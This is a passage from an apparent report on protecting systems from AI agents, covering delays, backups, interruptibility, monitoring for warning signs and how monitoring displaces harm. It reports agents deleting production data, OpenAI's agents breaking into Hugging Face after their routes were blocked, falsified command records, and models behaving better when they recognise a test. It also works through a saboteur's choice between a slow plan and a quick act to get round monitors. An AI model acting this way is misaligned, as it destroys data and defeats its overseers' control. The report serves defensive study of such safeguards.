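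A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before the data is gone. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday. The car rental offices that used the software were open on Saturday, and their staff would have noticed missing bookings, but a business that closed for a long weekend might have discovered the loss too late. Delays are also a problem when data must be deleted quickly, for instance when a company has published personal data by mistake.

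Railway's delay doesn't cover every kind of deletion either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad, who didn't mention an AI agent, asked for help after a command inside a database destroyed a business's bookings and financial records. The storage volume was intact, so the delay on deleting volumes did not apply. According to the accepted answer, Railway could not undo the command without existing backups. The customer had saved a copy of the underlying files and was trying to reconstruct the data from them.

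Slowing an action can work much like delaying it. With a limit of ten files a second, the clean-up script in the September case would have taken more than an hour and a half instead of 103 seconds, and the developer might have stopped it. The same limit would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single request removed everything.

### Separate backups and the ability to undo

Casper and Mindermann list interruptibility among their principles, meaning that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't interfere with the controls. When the harmful act is a single command, stopping the agent afterwards achieves little, so reversal matters most. They hold whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for reversal.

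Backups make a deletion reversible, but only if the same mistake can't destroy them. PocketOS could recover because Railway kept copies at another site. Railway's documentation describes tools for restoring a database to an earlier moment, which could help reverse deletions inside it. The documentation also describes a command for deleting backups, so a cautious company would keep at least one copy that its agent's credentials can't access.

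Even a successful recovery takes time. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that PocketOS had an outage of more than 30 hours. Companies also have to pay for storage and practise restoring their data, and they may lose whatever they recorded after the last copy. A backup can't undo a leak, so protecting secrets depends more on limiting access and checking messages before the agent sends them.

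Several imperfect safeguards can together give strong protection. Suppose an action check misses 17% of harmful deletions, people fail to cancel 10% of those during the delay, and 5% of restorations fail. If these failures are independent, only about one harmful deletion in 1,200 causes a permanent loss. But if one credential controls both the data and the backups, the failures aren't independent, and permanent losses could be far more common.

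### Why keep looking for warning signs?

Precursor-based monitoring is still necessary with these safeguards in place. Casper and Mindermann say their principles cover agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised, but not an agent that works as designed and effectively pursues the wrong goals. Such an agent might spend weeks gathering access in small steps, each of which passes a check. The nine weeks of misbehaviour before the Hugging Face intrusion show that slow threats can leave many signs, even if people don't always act on them.

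The records that a monitor reads are also useful after an incident, even if they are incomplete or partly falsified. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's agents, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages. According to Charnock and colleagues, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and techniques that falsified the record of the agents' commands affected about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The analysis cost roughly $400,000 in AI model fees.

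Monitoring might also deter some harm. An employee who knows that security staff read the logs may decide not to steal anything. It is less clear that this would work on AI agents, but some models behave better when they recognise a test, so they might also behave better if they believed someone was watching their real work. Deterrence can't prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder by mistake.

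### Does pushing harm towards quick acts help?

An adversary who expects a monitor to discover a slow plan may choose a quicker act instead. Monitoring still helps if the quicker act does less damage.

Suppose a saboteur can choose between a slow plan with a 50% chance of causing $100 million of damage and a quick act with a 90% chance of causing $10 million. The expected damage is $50 million for the slow plan and $9 million for the quick act. Monitoring stops 90% of slow plans that would otherwise succeed. Delays, backups and limits on access reduce the expected damage from the quick act to $2 million. The saboteur knows all this and picks the option with the higher expected damage.

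| Safeguards | Slow plan | Quick act | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $9 million | $50 million |
| Monitoring only | $5 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Limits on quick acts only | $50 million | $2 million | $50 million |
| Both | $5 million | $2 million | $5 million |

Monitoring is very valuable in this example, even though it can't detect the quick act. But a company that ignored displacement would expect $5 million of damage with monitoring alone, when it would actually be $9 million. Limits on quick acts reduce the damage only once monitoring has made the slow plan unattractive.

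Monitoring for preparation reduces harm only to the extent that quick acts do less damage than prepared ones. If an agent already has access to everything, it can do as much damage in one step as in a long campaign, so this monitoring hardly reduces the harm.

Displacement can also make things worse if the adversary isn't trying to do as much damage as possible. A thief who would have quietly copied a few files a month might take everything in one night and destroy the originals. A quick act also leaves less time than a slow plan for someone to lose interest or change their mind.

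Closing one route may lead an agent to do something just as serious or worse. After OpenAI blocked its agents' earlier routes to the internet, they broke into Hugging Face.

Displacement matters only when the harm is deliberate. Most known cases of sudden deletion by AI agents were mistakes, so monitoring would not have pushed those agents towards quicker acts, and removing it would not have slowed them down.
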